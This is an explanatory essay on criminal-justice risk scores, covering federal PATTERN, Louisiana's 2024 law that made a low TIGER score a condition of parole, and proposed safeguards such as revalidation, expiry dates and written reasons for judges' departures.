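The First Step Act, which Congress passed in December 2018, requires a risk assessment of virtually all federal prisoners, about 180,000 people at the time. The Justice Department had 180 days to develop a tool and announced one, called PATTERN, in July 2019. PATTERN predicts new crimes within three years of release and sorts people into minimum, low, medium and high risk. Prisoners who complete programs can earn credits toward leaving prison early, but generally only those at minimum or low risk can use the credits.

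PATTERN counts some facts that are fixed, such as criminal history and age at first conviction, and others that can change, such as rule violations during the current sentence and the number of programs completed. A prisoner can therefore improve his score, although the fixed facts may outweigh the ones he can change.

Louisiana's parole law is harsher. The state already used its risk level in parole decisions, but a low-risk label then only made parole easier to get, as Justia's *2020 Louisiana Laws* (2020) shows. A prisoner needed the votes of all three panel members without the label, but only two with it if he also met several other conditions.

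In March 2024, Governor Jeff Landry signed a bill that made a low-risk label a requirement for parole. Under the new law, summarized in the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest, Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024), every parole also requires a unanimous panel vote, three years without a major disciplinary offense, and completion of certain programs.

| Prisoner who meets the other conditions | Votes needed in 2020 | Votes needed since the 2024 law |
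|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Moderate or high risk | 3 of 3 | Parole not possible |

The digest gives August 1, 2024, as the effective date, but the legislature's bill history lists April 29. The requirement was still in the Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2* in July 2026. It mainly affects people already in prison, because a companion law, the Louisiana Legislature's *§574.22. Parole ineligibility* (2024), ended parole, with some exceptions, for offenses committed from August 2024 on.

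The score comes from a tool called TIGER, which the corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) built with a federal grant. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, told ProPublica that they meant it to identify the people who most needed counseling, treatment and job training. Parole officials began considering the scores in 2018. In 2021, LSU published an article that credited a low score with helping Theortric Givens win release after 44 years in prison.

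Two men with moderate scores show what the law changed. In 2021, a board member asked Alonzo Allen whether the tool might be wrong about him. Allen said it was, his warden praised his work in prison, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Calvin Alexander, who is 70, nearly blind and uses a wheelchair, had a similar record and the same risk level. Two months before his hearing in September 2024, officials wrote that he was no longer eligible. He could not improve his score, because TIGER counts facts such as age at first arrest, work history and past parole violations, but not what a prisoner has done to rehabilitate himself.

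About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, were rated moderate or high risk, though not all of them would otherwise have been eligible for parole. Between August 1 and December 13, 2024, the board canceled at least 70 hearings because of the score. Seven experts told ProPublica that no other state uses scores to automatically rule out large parts of its prison population for parole.

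Parole has since become rare in Louisiana. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the board had released 185 people after 714 hearings in Landry's two years in office, compared with 858 people after 1,785 hearings in the previous two. At the old approval rate of 48 percent, 714 hearings would have led to about 343 releases. By that estimate, about three-quarters of the drop came from fewer hearings and the rest from a lower approval rate.

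The score accounts for only part of either change. The law also lengthened the required period of good conduct, and the board's director, Francis Abbott, said that a 2017 reform had already released many of the easier cases. The approval rate fell even though the law now bars people with moderate or high scores from hearings. The unanimity rule, Landry's five new board members and a larger share of applicants with violent convictions could all have contributed.

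The law's sponsor, Senator Patrick McMath, said he wanted to clear unrealistic petitions out of the way of deserving ones. But the board's caseload had already fallen by 40 percent between 2016 and 2023.

Sonja Starr, the law professor who criticized risk scores at sentencing in 2014, told ProPublica that the rule appears to violate the constitutional ban on increasing a sentence retroactively. People sentenced before 2024 had a chance of parole that they can now lose because of a score. A search found no lawsuit or ruling on the score requirement, though one may exist.

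The experience of Pennsylvania's parole board gives some idea of how much the binding rule matters. The board began receiving computer forecasts of reoffending in 2013 but didn't have to follow them. A study by the criminologist Richard Berk found that it released roughly the same proportion of people with the forecasts as without.

### What the proposed safeguards would change

Garrett and Monahan, who surveyed Virginia's judges, propose a six-part plan for regulating the tools. They want public bodies to choose the criteria openly, define which outcomes and needs matter, and publish each tool so that researchers can test it. They also want officials to present scores in a form judges understand, structure the decision that follows, and keep monitoring the results. The plan is partly meant to make judges use the scores more, because Garrett and Monahan see it as a failure that judges often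 disregard them.

Regular local revalidation would keep a tool's predictions current. Suppose 30 in 100 defendants with a certain score miss court, and the county then starts sending text reminders that cut the number to 20. Until someone rechecks the tool, judges will set conditions based on the old rate. But revalidation has no effect if judges don't read the results. Pennsylvania has revalidated its sentencing tool, but most of the judges interviewed there didn't look at its notation.

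An expiry date, which Garrett and Monahan's plan does not include, would end a mandate unless the legislature renewed it. Opponents of Pennsylvania's 2010 mandate have to win a repeal to end it. If it had expired after five years, supporters would have needed a new vote to keep it, and the commission would have had a reason to produce evidence by then. But an expiry date alone is easy to get around. Kentucky's supreme court extended its one-year bail schedule pilot five times. A law could prevent this by allowing renewal only after a published evaluation of how the tool had affected release, detention and new arrests.

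Published override rates would show defendants and voters how much depends on the judge. Virginia's judges differed greatly in how often they gave low-risk offenders an alternative sentence. But the figures could mislead, since some judges have few cases and others have nowhere to send people for treatment. Garrett and Monahan want any feedback to take account of local services. Publishing rates by county would avoid singling out judges but hide much of the variation among them.

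Written reasons might make judges think harder before they depart from a recommendation. Garrett and Monahan suggest requiring judges to give a convincing reason when they disregard a low-risk rating that favors a lighter sentence. To save time, software could offer a menu of common reasons, such as the lack of a suitable local program. Choosing from a menu takes little more thought than the two-word explanations Kentucky's judges gave by phone, but the answers could still be useful. A legislature that saw "no program" hundreds of times from one county would know to spend money on programs there.

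Courts have been wary of requiring reasons for bail decisions. In a case from Harris County, Texas, where judges had often rejected recommendations to release defendants, a federal appeals court held that the bail system violated due process. But it thought that requiring written reasons for every denial of release would burden judges too much. Garrett and Monahan doubt that written reasons would have been enough, since a judge can explain each decision individually and still require money bail from every poor defendant.

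A serious objection to both requiring reasons and monitoring is that they can push judges toward the score even when it is wrong. If only departures need an explanation, following the tool is always less work. Suppose the invented bail judge, who accepts risks of up to 20 percent, treats writing a reason as a burden of 5 on the scale where the harm from a released defendant's misconduct is 50. She will now accept a risk of up to 30 percent if the tool recommends release but only 10 percent if it recommends detention, even though her view of the defendant hasn't changed.

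Garrett and Monahan's rule for low-risk offenders avoids half of this problem, because it adds work only when a judge is harsher than the score suggests. Their broader proposal doesn't, because it would let judges know that ignoring risk assessments will bring more scrutiny, much as departing from sentencing guidelines does. A judge who was lenient with a high-scoring 20-year-old because of his youth could face the same scrutiny as one who ignored the score out of habit. Requiring reasons for every decision, including decisions to follow a high score, would be more neutral but take more time.

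Independent review could help show whether pressure to follow a tool is justified. The First Step Act provides for an outside scientific committee, a public tool, and a review of demographic disparities every two years, although the government didn't release the data used to design that tool, PATTERN. Few state courts have anything comparable, and appeals are a poor substitute because challenges to bail and sentencing decisions rarely succeed. Reviewers would need data on judges' decisions as well as the tool's predictions. More pressure to follow the tool might have helped in the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, where most judges made results worse when they overrode it, but in Dane County it would have led to more unnecessary cash bail.
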